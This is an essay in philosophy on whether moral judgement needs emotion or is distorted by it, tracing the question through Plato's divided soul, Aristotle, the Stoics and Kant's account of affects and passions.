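# Whether moral judgement needs emotion or is clouded by it

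## Emotion, moral judgement and the claims in dispute

Philosophers have argued since antiquity about the role of emotion in judgements of right and wrong. They disagree about whether a person must feel something to make such judgements, and about whether feeling makes the judgements worse. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, is usually associated with the view that moral judgement requires emotion, and Plato and Immanuel Kant with the view that emotion clouds it. In recent decades psychologists and neuroscientists have added evidence from experiments and clinical cases. The dispute now also applies to machines, which may feel nothing but make more and more decisions about people.

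An ordinary case shows where emotion might play a part in moral judgement. A clerk in a town planning office works through building applications in the order they arrived. A builder slides an envelope of cash across the counter and asks her to move his file to the top. She notices that something is at stake, since the cash is not a tip and other people are waiting. She judges that taking the money would be wrong. She may understand that it would be wrong because it cheats the people in the queue and betrays those who rely on her office. She may feel moved to push the envelope back. If she keeps it, she may feel guilty that evening.

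Any of these can happen without the others. The clerk might judge the bribe wrong and take it anyway, or refuse it only because of a camera, without thinking about right and wrong. A trainee might know from the staff handbook that bribes are wrong without understanding why. Only the verdict is a moral judgement in the sense used here, and good behaviour is poor evidence of one. Kauppinen (2022), in *What Roles Do Emotions Play in Morality?*, points out that worker ants sacrifice themselves for the colony, yet nobody credits them with moral thoughts. Bad behaviour is equally poor evidence that a moral judgement is missing. Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, complains that the neurologist Antonio Damasio and others do too little to separate what their patients judge from what they decide to do.

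The clerk may reach her verdict very quickly, but its speed does not show whether she reached it through emotion or inference. In *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment*, May (2018) treats reasoning as inference, in which a person forms a new belief from beliefs already held. People can do this quickly and without noticing. For example, an employee picks up something odd in her boss's manner and finds herself convinced that she is about to lose her job.

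### What an emotion is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) separates six components of fear, using the example of a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. She takes the bear to be dangerous (evaluative), her heart speeds up (physiological), she has an unpleasant feeling (phenomenological), her jaw drops (expressive), she wants to run (behavioural), and her attention fixes on the animal (mental). The clerk's indignation has much the same components, though they are less visible. She takes the builder's offer as an insult to her honesty, her face grows hot, and she wants him gone.

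An emotion also has an object. In fearing the bear, the hiker takes it to be dangerous. Someone who is angry about something takes it to be a slight or a wrong. An emotion, unlike a toothache, can therefore fit or fail to fit the facts. The hiker's fear is misplaced, for example, if the bear turns out to be a tree stump.

An emotion can be defined as a mental state that is directed at something and usually combines an evaluation, a bodily change, a feeling and a readiness to act. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, theorists mostly agree on these typical features but disagree about what an emotion fundamentally is. Some consider the feeling essential, others the readiness to act or the evaluation. Two theories matter most for the dispute over moral judgement because they differ over whether an emotion is a kind of thought.

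In *Emotions as Judgments of Value and Importance*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that an emotion is a judgement that something beyond one's control matters greatly to one's own life. She takes the idea from the Stoics, an ancient school of philosophy that divided judging into two stages. The world first appears a certain way to a person, who then accepts that appearance, rejects it or holds back. On this view, a person who accepts that someone they deeply love is gone for good is already grieving.

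Anger requires more beliefs. The angry person must believe that someone has willingly damaged her or someone close to her, that the damage is serious, and that it would be right to punish whoever did it. Nussbaum describes flying home to her dying mother and feeling angry at the flight attendants for smiling. Her anger went away as soon as she reflected that they meant no offence. Bodily changes usually accompany emotions, but she does not think emotions require them. If her pulse had stayed below sixty throughout, nobody would have concluded that she was not grieving.

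The standard objection concerns people who sincerely judge that flying is safe but remain terrified of it. If fear is the judgement that one is in danger, they seem to believe both that they are in danger and that they are not. Another difficulty is that babies and animals appear to have emotions but probably cannot assent to propositions. Philosophy Talk's *Emotions, Judgments, and Mattering* also objects that being angry feels like something, while judging that one has been wronged need not. Nussbaum replies that judging can itself be violent and moving, that it need not involve words, and that people do hold contradictory judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that her critics suspect that stretching the word "judgement" far enough makes the theory true but uninformative.

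In *Is Emotion a Form of Perception?* (2006), the philosopher Jesse Prinz divides theories of emotion into cognitive ones, which make evaluative thoughts essential, and non-cognitive ones, which allow an emotion to occur without any thought. Prinz's own body-based theory derives from that of the nineteenth-century psychologist William James. James proposed that we are afraid because we tremble, rather than the reverse, and that fear is simply the awareness of the trembling and the racing heart. The physiologist Walter Cannon later objected that the heart and gut behave much the same way in fear and in anger, so awareness of them could not distinguish the two emotions.

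Prinz answers that an emotion is a perception of bodily change that has a function. A smoke alarm's noise means fire because the alarm is there to detect fire. In the same way, the perception of a racing heart can mean danger if its function is to detect danger. Barlassina and Newen (2014), in *The Role of Bodily Perception in Emotion*, accept that perceiving the body is part of an emotion, but argue that this perception must be combined with a representation of the thing outside the body, such as a bear.

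Theories that liken emotion to perception can more easily explain the frightened flyer. A pencil in a glass of water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight, and a flight can likewise still seem dangerous to someone who knows it is safe. But most people think the fear is a little irrational, whereas seeing the pencil as bent is not irrational at all.

### Reason against emotion

The choice between these theories changes what the moral dispute is about. If Nussbaum is right, the clerk's anger at the builder already includes the belief that he has knowingly done something wrong. It then makes little sense to ask whether she condemned him through reason or through anger, and to that extent the contrast between reason and emotion is false.

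The old contrast between emotion and judgement is only partly false, though. Nussbaum claims that emotions are judgements, but it does not follow that all moral judgements are emotions. The judgements she has in mind concern things that matter greatly in the life of the person judging. The clerk can also judge that an official in ancient Rome did wrong to take bribes, and feel nothing. More of the contrast survives on Prinz's theory, because perceiving one's own hot face is clearly different from believing that bribery is unfair, and one can sensibly ask what the perception contributes to the belief.

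The difficulty remains for people who take no side between the theories. May gives the example of anger at the theft of a wallet. The victim may condemn the theft because of the raw feeling or because of the belief that the thief had no justification. The two occur together, so an experimenter who makes people angry about a theft cannot easily tell which one led to the judgement. May concludes that the view that moral judgement rests on emotion is distinctive only if the feeling itself produces the judgement. If the evaluation within the emotion produces it, those who ground moral judgement in reason can count the case as support for their own view.

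Even if emotions are judgements, they can be false. Nussbaum notes that the Stoics, whose theory she adapts, thought all grief rested on a mistake about what has value. One can therefore agree with her about what emotions are and still think they mislead people.

### Moral emotions, empathy and consciousness

Moral emotions are those tied to the interests of others or to right and wrong. Nerantzi (2025), in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, defines them as emotions linked to the well-being of other people or of society, and adds that they typically develop later than basic emotions such as fear and vary more with culture. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt sorts them into four families: those that express condemnation of others (contempt, anger and disgust), those about oneself (shame, embarrassment and guilt), those that respond to suffering (compassion), and those that respond to what others do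 well (gratitude and elevation, the uplift of seeing someone do good).

The boundary between moral and other emotions is loose. Anger is a moral emotion when its object is a bribe, but not when it is a jammed printer. An emotion outside all four families can still influence a moral judgement. Kauppinen says, for example, that envious people easily find flaws in those they envy.

Empathy often appears on lists of moral emotions, but Nerantzi argues that it is strictly a process rather than an emotion. The process has three parts: working out what another person is going through, sharing the feeling to some degree, and wanting to respond to it. A good swindler is skilled at the first part but may lack the third. The claim that morality needs empathy is therefore vague until its author specifies which part.

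Phenomenal consciousness means having experiences that feel like something to the one who has them. Many of these experiences, such as the taste of chocolate, involve no emotion. Theories differ on whether there can be emotion without phenomenal consciousness. Nerantzi holds that truly feeling an emotion requires at least a conscious subject. Other writers speak of unconscious emotions, such as an unnoticed fear of failure that shapes a whole career. Theories that treat emotion as essentially evaluation or readiness to act leave some room for these. A person who never feels guilt is still conscious, so evidence that someone lacks guilt is not evidence that they lack consciousness.

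### The necessity claim and the distortion claim

Rationalism here means the view that moral judgement comes from reason and does not depend on feeling. Sentimentalism is the view that moral judgement, or moral value itself, depends on feeling. Each term covers several views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) distinguishes sentimentalist theories about what causes moral thoughts, what they consist in, what makes them true, and how people come to know or understand them. A philosopher can hold any one of these theories without the others.

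The claim that morality needs emotion, or the necessity claim, is just as loose until one adds what emotion is needed for. It has at least four versions:

- The learning version holds that without emotion nobody would come to make moral judgements. Had the clerk never felt guilt or pity while growing up, she would have no idea of wrongness to apply to the envelope. Having learned, she might now apply it quite coldly.
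- The making version holds that emotion, or at least a disposition to feel it, has to play a part in the verdict itself, even for an experienced adult.
- The understanding version allows that someone without emotion could use the word "wrong" in all the right places, like the trainee with the handbook, and denies that such a person would grasp what makes the acts wrong.
- The acting version holds that without emotion the clerk could reach her verdict and it would leave her unmoved.

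Evidence for one version of the claim that moral judgement needs emotion can easily be mistaken for evidence for another. May, for instance, allows that feelings might be necessary for normal moral development and motivation, which leaves the learning and acting versions open. But May opposes the making version, denying that anyone has shown feelings to be necessary for mature moral judgement.

Eggers examines the making version as Prinz and the philosopher Hanno Sauer defend it, and reads their claim that emotion is necessary as describing a psychological regularity with no known exceptions, not a truth of logic. They mean that some emotions are necessary, not every emotion. One clear case of a person who makes moral judgements without any of the relevant emotions would then count heavily against their view. In practice, the dispute tends to shift to whether such a person is really making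 moral judgements.

The distortion claim is that emotion makes moral judgements less accurate or less fair. The strong form is that emotion always does this, so a single case in which compassion or indignation improved a verdict would refute it. The weak form is that emotion does this under certain conditions, which its defender has to state. For example, the person judging may have a personal stake, or the emotion may be incidental, meaning that its cause has nothing to do with the act being judged, as when the clerk is still furious about a parking ticket. Hardly anyone would deny every version of the weak form, so the interesting disagreement is over which conditions matter and how much.

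Both forms need a standard for measuring the distortion. Accuracy presupposes that some moral verdicts are correct, which not all philosophers grant. Fairness is easier to check. If the clerk excuses her friend for something she condemns in a stranger, and the cases don't otherwise differ, something has gone wrong whatever the right verdict was.

Whether moral judgement needs emotion and whether emotion clouds it are separate questions, though people often present the two claims as rivals. In Kauppinen's summary, Hume is among those who think certain emotions are necessary to moral thought or virtue, while Kant is among those who think they distort it or, at best, follow from verdicts that reason has already reached. Emotion could be necessary and harmless, unnecessary and harmful, or neither necessary nor harmful, if guilt and indignation only follow verdicts that would have been the same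 without them.

Moral judgement could both need emotion and be clouded by it, just as sight needs eyes that can be short-sighted. The early sentimentalists saw feeling in roughly this way. The Earl of Shaftesbury, writing around 1700, traced moral approval to a kind of second-order liking, a feeling about one's own and other people's motives, and admitted that rage or lust could overpower it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume based approval on shared feeling and also saw that people most readily share the feelings of those close to them, a bias they then have to correct.

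It is awkward, though not contradictory, to hold both that every moral verdict needs emotion and that emotion always makes verdicts worse. If both are true, every verdict is distorted, and there is no better, emotionless verdict to compare it with. Someone who held both views would have to compare verdicts made with more and with less emotion, or appeal to a moral truth that no human judgement reaches without distortion.

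Popular accounts tend to attribute the strong form of the claim, that emotion always clouds moral judgement, to Plato and Kant. In *Can Machines Become Moral?*, an essay published by Big Questions Online in October 2016, the philosopher Don Howard sets aside the questions of whether there can be morality without emotion and whether, "as Plato and Kant argued, emotion always clouds our moral reasoning". He makes the remark in passing and cites no passage from either philosopher. If Plato or Kant thought even one emotion useful in moral reasoning, the word "always" overstates his view.

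## Plato on how desire and anger oppose or support reason

People who cite Plato against emotion usually have in mind Book IV of the *Republic*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC that Paul Shorey translated in 1930. Its main speaker, Socrates, has just described a good city with three classes: rulers, soldiers who help them, and people who make money. The city is just when each class does its own work. Socrates then asks whether the soul has three corresponding parts, so that we learn with one, feel anger with another and want food and sex with a third, or whether the whole soul is at work each time.

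### The argument for a divided soul

Socrates starts from the principle that one thing cannot do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same thing. A man who stands still while waving his hands is not an exception, because one part of him is at rest and another is moving. A top spinning on one spot is still with respect to its axis and moving with respect to its circumference. So when something seems to do opposites at once, one should look for two parts or two respects. Socrates offers the principle as a hypothesis and accepts that all the conclusions he draws from it will fail if it proves false.

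Socrates continues that wanting something and refusing it are opposites, like pulling a thing closer and pushing it away. Yet thirsty people sometimes refuse to drink. A patient whose doctor has forbidden water may want the glass and refuse it at the same moment. If the principle holds, the wanting and the refusing must belong to different parts of the soul. Socrates says that the refusal comes from calculation and the wanting from "affections and diseases". He calls the part that calculates rational, and the part that hungers, thirsts and lusts appetitive.

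Socrates argues that thirst is simply a desire for drink, so it can make a person want to drink whether or not she thinks drinking is good for her. This answers the objection that everyone desires good things, and that thirst is therefore a desire for good drink. If the objection were right, a thirsty patient who refuses to drink might only have changed her mind about whether drinking is good, and a single faculty could explain both her thirst and her refusal.

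The principle applies only to opposite attitudes to the same thing, so not every conflict between appetites divides the soul. Someone who is thirsty but too sleepy to get up desires two different things that she can't have at once. A smoker who both craves a cigarette and is revolted by it is a harder case, because both reactions look like appetite. The principle can show that a soul in conflict has more than one part, but not how many. For the number three, Plato relies on the comparison with the city and on two stories.

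### Leontius and Odysseus

The remaining candidate for a separate part of the soul is spirit, or *thumos*, which feels anger, shame and pride. Glaucon, who is answering Socrates' questions, guesses that anger belongs with the appetites. Socrates responds with a story about Leontius, who was walking up to Athens from its harbour when he noticed corpses at the place of execution. He wanted to look but was also disgusted, and for a while he resisted and covered his head. Then the desire overpowered him, and he ran up to the bodies with his eyes wide open and shouted at his eyes, "There, ye wretches, take your fill of the fine spectacle!" Leontius was angry with his own desire, so Socrates concludes that anger and appetite are different.

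Socrates and Glaucon also argue that spirit is different from reason. Glaucon observes that children are full of rage from birth, whereas most of them acquire reason late and some never do. Socrates agrees and adds that animals have spirit too. He then quotes a line from Homer's *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus comes home to find his maids sleeping with the men who are courting his wife. Odysseus wants to punish the maids at once but makes himself wait: "He smote his breast and chided thus his heart." Socrates takes the line to show the part of Odysseus that has thought about better and worse rebuking the part that is angry without thinking.

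But anger does not give Odysseus a false view of right and wrong. The philosopher Rachel Singpurwalla points out in *Why Spirit Is the Natural Ally of Reason* that his reason advises him to wait until he can take a more powerful revenge, not to ignore the insult. Renaut adds in *Thumos and doxa as intermediates in the Republic* that this calculation is rational without necessarily being just. Since the conflict is about timing, the story shows that anger can make someone impatient, which is a much weaker charge than clouding moral judgement.

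### Whether desire changes a belief or defeats it

Plato does not say explicitly what happens to Leontius's judgement when he loses his struggle. On one reading, his desire changes his mind, so that he believes looking is best as he runs forward and regrets it later. On the other reading, he still believes that he should not look, but looks anyway. Philosophers call acting against one's own present judgement akrasia, or weakness of will. Desire clouds his judgement only on the first reading.

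Gabriela Carone defends the first reading, and Christopher Bobonich argues against her in *Agency in Plato's Republic*. His best argument rests on the order of Plato's proof. Leontius' spirit opposes looking throughout. If his reason had come to favour looking, even briefly, then reason and spirit would have disagreed, and Plato would already have shown that they are different parts. But Plato thinks he still has to show this, so he goes on to discuss children, animals and Odysseus. Leontius' reason must therefore have sided with his disgust all along. Plato also generalises from the story to people whose desires force them to act contrary to their calculation, which would be misleading if their calculation had changed.

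Bobonich also cites the word Leontius shouts at his eyes, *kakodaimones*, the literal opposite of "happy". Judging what makes for happiness is reason's job, so he takes the shout to express reason's judgement. This is weaker evidence, because a disgusted man may curse his eyes without having any considered view of happiness. A passage in Plato's *Phaedrus* (in Harold North Fowler's 1914 translation) supports him better. It describes the soul as a charioteer with two horses, and the bad horse drags the charioteer and the good horse towards a beautiful boy while they pull back indignantly, the charioteer not having changed his mind.

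Other passages support the idea that desire changes belief. Just before the argument about parts, Plato compares educating soldiers to dyeing wool. Their beliefs about what they should fear must be colourfast, because pleasure, pain, fear and desire can wash them out like strong detergents. *Perceiving Virtue* (Saldaña, 2023) collects several passages in which desires take over a person's judgement. In one, from Book VIII, appetites occupy a young man's soul like an enemy seizing an undefended citadel. They corrupt his moral opinions, so that he ends up calling insolence good breeding and shamelessness courage.

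Plato therefore seems to have thought that both things happen. Bobonich allows that the lower parts of the soul may influence reason mainly by changing what it believes, and insists only that they do not always work this way. If he is right about Leontius, the most famous example, then Leontius is a poor illustration of clouded judgement, because his judgement stayed sound to the end and the emotion in the story, his angry disgust, supported it.

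### Spirit as the ally of reason

Plato's Socrates says that when desire and reason conflict, spirit takes reason's side, and that neither he nor Glaucon has ever known it to join the desires against reason. In his example, a man's anger depends on what he believes is just. The nobler the man is, the less able he is to feel angry at someone who makes him go cold and hungry as a just punishment. But if he believes that someone has wronged him, his spirit boils, and he endures cold and hunger until he wins or dies, or until reason calls his spirit back as a shepherd calls a dog.

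Euripides' Medea is an obvious counterexample to Plato's claim that spirit (*thumos*) is reason's natural helper. About to kill her children, she says that she knows what evil she is going to do and that her *thumos* is stronger than her deliberations. Shorey notes that Plato would not have accepted this psychology, and that Plato is describing how spirit normally acts when nothing has corrupted it. Plato does say that a bad upbringing can spoil spirit and stop it from helping reason. But this condition makes his claim harder to test, because a defender can always attribute anger like Medea's to her upbringing.

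Plato's *Timaeus*, a dialogue about the making of the universe, locates the alliance between reason and spirit in the body. Wilburn (2014), in *The Spirited Part of the Soul in Plato’s Timaeus*, explains that the gods put spirit in the chest, close enough to the head to hear reason, and appetite below the midriff. When reason reports an injustice, either an attack from outside or a rebellion by the appetites, spirit boils over and the heart quickly sends the alarm through the blood vessels. On Wilburn's account, spirit is no more intelligent than appetite. Both receive reason's messages through perception and imagination, but only spirit is disposed to care about them.

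Here reason reaches the verdict and anger follows. This goes against the making version of the necessity claim, on which emotion must play a part in the verdict itself. But in the *Laws*, a late work, Plato holds that a soul cannot fight injustice without the capacity for righteous indignation.

It is less clear where spirit gets its idea of what deserves anger or shame. Many scholars, including Justin Gosling, Angela Hobbs and Rachana Kamtekar, think that spirit seeks self-respect, and that people get their idea of someone worth respecting from their society. On this view, Leontius is ashamed because Athenians think it shameful to gape at corpses. Renaut similarly says that spirit gives force and personal importance to opinions it does not form, and that its objects are social constructions based on what a city values.

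Singpurwalla agrees that spirit seeks self-respect but denies that society sets the standard for it. Plato says that a bad upbringing can corrupt spirit's alliance with reason, which implies that the alliance doesn't depend on a good upbringing. Nothing suggests that Leontius had the education Plato recommends, yet his spirit resists his appetite. If "natural ally" meant only that spirit ought to obey reason, Plato could have called the appetites natural allies too, but he doesn't.

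Singpurwalla proposes that people gain self-respect by living up to their own reasoned view of how to behave when appetite pulls the other way. She supports this with an image from Book IX of the *Republic*, in which the soul is a human being, a lion and a many-headed beast joined together. The human being is reason and the lion is spirit. In an unjust person, the human being is too weak to resist the other two, and they drag it about. Singpurwalla thinks the image is meant to shame us, because we identify with our conclusions about what we should do and feel weak when we fail to act on them.

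Singpurwalla's account explains Leontius better, since Plato describes his case as one of desire against calculation and says nothing about what other people would think. The rival view better explains the people who love honour in Books VIII and IX, who want victory and a high reputation, and the money-lover, whose spirit admires only the rich. Singpurwalla treats the money-lover as a deviation from what spirit naturally wants. Even if she is right, shame isn't an independent guide to right and wrong, because it makes people aware of falling short of their own standards, and those standards may be bad.

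### What children learn before they can reason

Plato therefore cares a great deal about how people acquire their standards, and he starts with small children. In Book IV, Socrates warns against new styles of music. Adeimantus, another speaker, adds that lawlessness in music gradually changes people's characters, then their business dealings and finally the laws. Children who absorb a sense of order from their games and songs will later rediscover good manners, such as keeping quiet in front of their elders, without needing a law.

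This education takes place before the age of twenty and consists of stories, poetry, music and physical training. According to Book III, well-trained children enjoy fine things and feel disgust at shameful ones before they can understand why, and they welcome the reasons when they later learn them. This comes close to the learning version of the necessity claim, which is that people need emotion to become able to make moral judgements. Plato does not say that this is the only way to learn right from wrong, but he thinks that children who have learned to love the wrong things will have trouble recognising good reasons later.

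Scholars disagree about which part of the soul this education trains. The usual case for spirit, as Saldaña sets it out, is that the stories are about honour and shame, which are spirit's concerns, and that young children have plenty of spirit and hardly any reason. Singpurwalla replies that Plato assigns the content of the stories to reason, or to what will become reason, while physical training strengthens spirit, and rhythm and harmony calm it enough to listen.

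Saldaña goes further and argues that early education must already include explanations. Habit works through repetition, but some of the hardest tests, such as losing a parent, cannot be practised. A person who has been drilled to stay calm without understanding why may have nothing to fall back on when such a loss comes. In an earlier article, *The Struggle with(in) Leontius' Soul* (2021), he argues that Leontius' reason resists first and his spirit joins in only after appetite has overpowered reason. If so, reason has a kind of disgust of its own.

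### How far Plato thought that emotion clouds judgement

Plato is most hostile to desire and emotion in the *Phaedo*, which Fowler also translated in 1914. On the day of his execution, Socrates tells his friends that a philosopher avoids pleasures, desires, griefs and fears as far as possible. He says they can lead to illness and wasted money, but their greatest harm is that anyone who feels intense pleasure or pain is "compelled to believe" that whatever caused it is very distinct and very true, when it is not. Each such feeling, he says, fastens the soul to the body like a nail and makes it accept whatever the body says is true.

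Socrates claims that strong feelings distort every human soul's view of what is real. He mainly means feelings about visible things, which Plato thinks less real than what the mind grasps by thought alone. Someone who has such a feeling mistakes a meal or a wound for the most real thing there is. This could spoil moral judgement, since a person may betray a friend to avoid pain that seems to matter more than anything else. Socrates does not say that indignation at a betrayal would mislead in the same way.

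Plato is more moderate about grief in Book X of the *Republic*. Socrates says that a good man who has lost his son cannot avoid feeling pain, but will be moderate in his grief and will hold back more in company than alone. Reason and law require him to stay as calm as he can, because nobody knows what is really good or bad in such events and because grief gets in the way of deliberation, which is what he most needs. Socrates says he should act like a dice player who makes the best of the throw, not like a child who holds the sore place and howls.

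Plato's attack on tragedy follows from this. In the theatre even the best people enjoy watching a hero weep, though they would be ashamed to behave that way themselves. They let down their guard because the sorrows belong to someone else, but this strengthens their pity and makes it harder to restrain when they suffer themselves. Comedy similarly makes people more prone to buffoonery, and poetry in general strengthens lust and anger. Poetry also pleases a part of the soul that cannot tell the greater from the less, and so it encourages people to misjudge what matters. Socrates would admit no poetry into his city except hymns to the gods and praises of good men.

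Plato complains that poetry waters feelings that people ought to dry up, and that it lets those feelings rule when they ought to be ruled. These are different demands, since one cannot rule a feeling that has dried up. His remarks on the grieving father suggest that he mostly wants the feelings under control. Many people would also dispute his psychology. Weeping at a play might equally leave someone calmer afterwards, or quicker to notice the suffering of others, and Plato supports his view only by observing that pity is hard to restrain once it has grown strong.

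The *Phaedrus* is the hardest text to reconcile with the popular picture of Plato. Socrates first argues that a boy should prefer a suitor who is not in love, since the lover is mad. He then retracts this, saying that some kinds of madness, including love, are gifts from the gods and the source of the greatest blessings. He compares the soul to a chariot whose charioteer is reason. The charioteer warms and fills with yearning at the sight of the beloved, so reason has longings of its own. Modesty holds the good horse back. *Contemplation and Self-mastery in Plato's Phaedrus* points out that all three parts of the soul can be drawn to one beautiful boy, and that this attraction can lead them to recollect the true nature of beauty and grow wings. Falling in love brings the lover nearer to the truth, but only if the charioteer controls the bad horse.

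Plato thought emotion often clouds judgement, but not that it always does. He blames intense pleasure and pain, uncontrolled grief, fear, and untrained appetites. Some of these appetites, such as hunger and thirst, are not emotions in the sense of evaluations that come with feelings and a readiness to act. He praises shame and anger in people with a good upbringing, and he gives love a part in the discovery of truth. He holds the weak form of the distortion claim, saying that feeling misleads when it is very strong, when bad habits have shaped it, or when reason follows it. The *Phaedo* comes closest to the strong form, but even there Socrates advises keeping away from feelings only as far as one can.

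### Aristotle and the Stoics

Aristotle, Plato's student, developed the idea that feelings can support reason. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that virtue partly consists of feeling correctly. A good person feels fear, anger and pity at the right times, towards the right people and for the right reasons, and can go wrong by feeling too little as well as too much. To Aristotle, someone who never gets angry at what deserves anger seems a fool. If the clerk in the planning office refuses the bribe while longing for the cash, she is self-controlled but not fully virtuous, because a fully virtuous clerk would not be tempted.

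Aristotle thought feelings were not always reliable. He compares anger to a hasty servant who runs off before hearing the whole of an order, because anger moves a person to take revenge as soon as reason identifies an insult. In the *Rhetoric* he objects to speakers who stir up anger, envy or pity in a jury, since these emotions can distort its verdict. He compares this to bending a carpenter's ruler before using it. But he also held that a person without the right emotions lacks part of virtue.

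The Stoics, whose school began in Athens around 300 BC, rejected the divided soul. They held that an adult has a single rational mind, and that passions such as grief and fear are false judgements which that mind has accepted. In their view, only virtue is truly good and only vice truly bad, so a person who grieves over lost money or a lost child is mistaken about what is good. Because they saw no sense in moderating a mistake, the Stoics wanted to remove the passions altogether, an ideal that later influenced Kant. Their wise person would still have some calm feelings based on true judgements, such as joy in acting well.

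On this theory, Leontius's desire to look and his refusal to look never occur at the same moment. Chrysippus, the school's most important theorist, explained such struggles as one mind switching between two judgements too quickly to notice. This removes the simultaneous conflict that Plato's argument depends on. The theory also implies that every passion clouds judgement by definition, since a passion is a false judgement. A later Stoic, Posidonius, thought Chrysippus had gone too far. Like Plato, he pointed to the anger and desires of children and animals, which cannot be mistakes of reason.

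The two traditions disagreed most sharply over anger. Seneca, a Roman Stoic of the first century AD, reports the Aristotelian view that anger is useful as long as it serves as a soldier and not as the commander. Plato gives spirit much the same role. Seneca answers that anger which obeyed reason would no longer be anger, and that a judge can punish a criminal without it. He was less strict about grief, and says in a letter that it would be inhuman, and no virtue, to look at the funeral of someone close with the same eyes as one saw them in life.

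## Kant on how feeling misleads the will and how it serves duty

Kant admired the Stoics' self-command, and readers have often thought he shared their wish to be rid of feeling. The main evidence for this reading is an example near the start of his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A philanthropist who has always enjoyed making others happy loses all his sympathy because of a grief of his own. He can still help people in need, but their need no longer moves him. He overcomes this numbness and helps anyway, simply because it is his duty, and Kant says his action now has genuine moral worth for the first time. Kant adds that a man who is cold by temperament and indifferent to others' suffering can also have a far higher worth than a good-natured one.

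### What the philanthropist shows

Borges (2019) points out in *Emotion, Reason, and Action in Kant* that the philanthropist had no vain or selfish motive when he helped others in happier days, and that Kant calls such actions right and amiable. But they lack moral worth, by which Kant means the special value that earns esteem for a person's character.

Kant argues that sympathy leads to right action only by luck. He compares it with the love of honour, which deserves praise but not esteem when it happens to lead to something useful. The philosopher Barbara Herman gives the example of an onlooker who, out of sympathy, helps a man struggling with a heavy load. The man is a thief carrying his loot. The onlooker would have felt the same sympathy for an honest removal man, and the feeling gives him no reason to ask whose goods they are, as a concern to do right would.

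The example resembles an experiment that removes one of two possible causes. While the philanthropist enjoyed helping, nobody could tell whether duty alone would have moved him. If he still helps once the enjoyment has gone, we can see that duty is enough. It doesn't follow that the enjoyment was bad, or that an action loses its worth whenever someone enjoys it. Richard Henson, whom Borges discusses, distinguished two views that readers find in Kant. On the first, an action has moral worth only if the person had no inclination to do it. On the second, the sense of duty must be present and strong enough to have sufficed, whatever else the person felt. The first view has the odd result that a volunteer's work loses its worth once she grows fond of the people she helps. On the second, her work keeps its worth as long as her sense of duty would have been enough without that fondness.

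Kant's contemporary Friedrich Schiller mocked the view that feeling misleads the will in verse. His speaker enjoys helping his friends, worries that he is therefore not virtuous, and is told to despise them and then do his duty with aversion. Vilhauer (2024), in *Kant on Rational Sympathy*, replies that this is unfair, since Kant never suggests that anyone should avoid sympathy or cultivate dislike. That seems right, but it does not answer the more serious complaint that the *Groundwork* can still be read as claiming that a person with no sympathy at all could do everything that matters morally.

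One Kantian answer relies on a distinction in Kant's lectures, highlighted by Lara Denis, between frigidity and cold-blooded love. Frigidity is a lack of the feeling through which other people's condition affects us, whereas cold-blooded love is love without agitation. Vilhauer suggests that the philanthropist may be cold-blooded without being frigid, though he admits that this does not fit comfortably with the whole text. The reading is strained because Kant calls the man's sympathy extinguished. *Rational Beings with Emotional Needs* (Paytas 2015) gives a better answer, arguing that moral worth is only one of the things Kant values. Virtuous people must be ready to act from duty, but they don't become more virtuous by doing as many things as possible from duty.

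### How an affect blocks comparison

In the *Groundwork*, Kant explains why sympathy is unreliable but says little about how feelings disturb thought. He worked this out in the 1790s, when he separated affects from passions. *A Life Without Affects and Passions* (Formosa, 2011) describes an affect as a brief eruption of feeling that prevents a person from reflecting while it lasts. For Kant, a feeling is an affect because the person fails to compare it with the sum of all their other feelings, not because it is intense, so someone can be extremely happy and still think clearly.

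Kant's example is a rich man whose servant clumsily breaks a rare and beautiful crystal goblet. If the man compared this loss with all the pleasures his wealth still offers him, he would think little of it. Instead he gives himself over completely to this one pain and feels as if his whole happiness were gone. He has lost something, but he misjudges how much it matters. Kant allows for much deeper grief over the death of a wife or child, and objects only to deliberately brooding on it as a sorrow that will end only with one's own life.

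An affect can make a person choose a bad end or pursue a good one badly. For example, someone overcome by sympathy may pull an injured cyclist to his feet when the cyclist should lie still. One case in Kant's lectures bears directly on moral judgement. A judge's sympathy becomes an affect, and he then fails to hand down a just sentence. Vilhauer suggests that the judge's error may be like the rich man's. On this reading, the judge's sympathy fixes on one feature of another person's experience and exaggerates its importance for that person's life as a whole.

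Kant calls affects childish and weak, but he does not count them as vices and says they can coexist with the best will. He even thought some were good for the body, and that anger can aid digestion fairly reliably. People are responsible for encouraging an affect, or for never training themselves, but not for its onset. For example, a commander in his dressing gown who hears that the enemy is approaching cannot decide whether his heart will miss a beat. When there is time, Kant recommends turning one's attention elsewhere, as a man who feels vaguely unwell gets on with the day's business.

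Kant also denies that emotions are judgements, unlike the Stoics and Nussbaum. In his example, a poor but decent son inherits money from a loving but stingy father. The son feels joy but disapproves of feeling it. Formosa takes this to explain why emotions cannot be judgements, since the son's joy conflicts with his judgement. But the example doesn't establish this, because the joy might itself be the judgement that the money is good for him, and the disapproval a second judgement, about the joy.

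### How a passion takes over choice

Kant defines a passion as an inclination, or habitual desire, that reason can control only with difficulty or not at all. A passion lasts, and it leaves a person able to think. A man set on revenge may plan it calmly and correctly for years, but he can't weigh his wish for revenge against everything else he wants. Kant describes an ambitious man who also wants people to love him, enjoys company and needs to stay solvent. His ambition blinds him to all this, so he overlooks the risk of ending up hated and poor.

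Passions can corrupt moral judgement even when a person is calm. A vengeful man may reason well about how to get revenge but no longer examine whether he should seek it, so advising him to calm down before judging would be useless. He may tell himself that he is seeking justice, and Kant thinks that an honest desire for justice can itself turn into a passion for retaliation. Even kindness, in Kant's view, becomes morally reprehensible once it is a passion.

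Kant calls all passions evil. Formosa defends him by arguing that some passions, such as the craving to dominate, involve using other people directly, while others do harm by making a person neglect what he owes, as when a gambler's passion blinds him to his family's claims. Kant also says that passions are always directed at other people, not things. Greed for money looks like an exception, but Kant adds that people value possessions partly for the influence they give over others.

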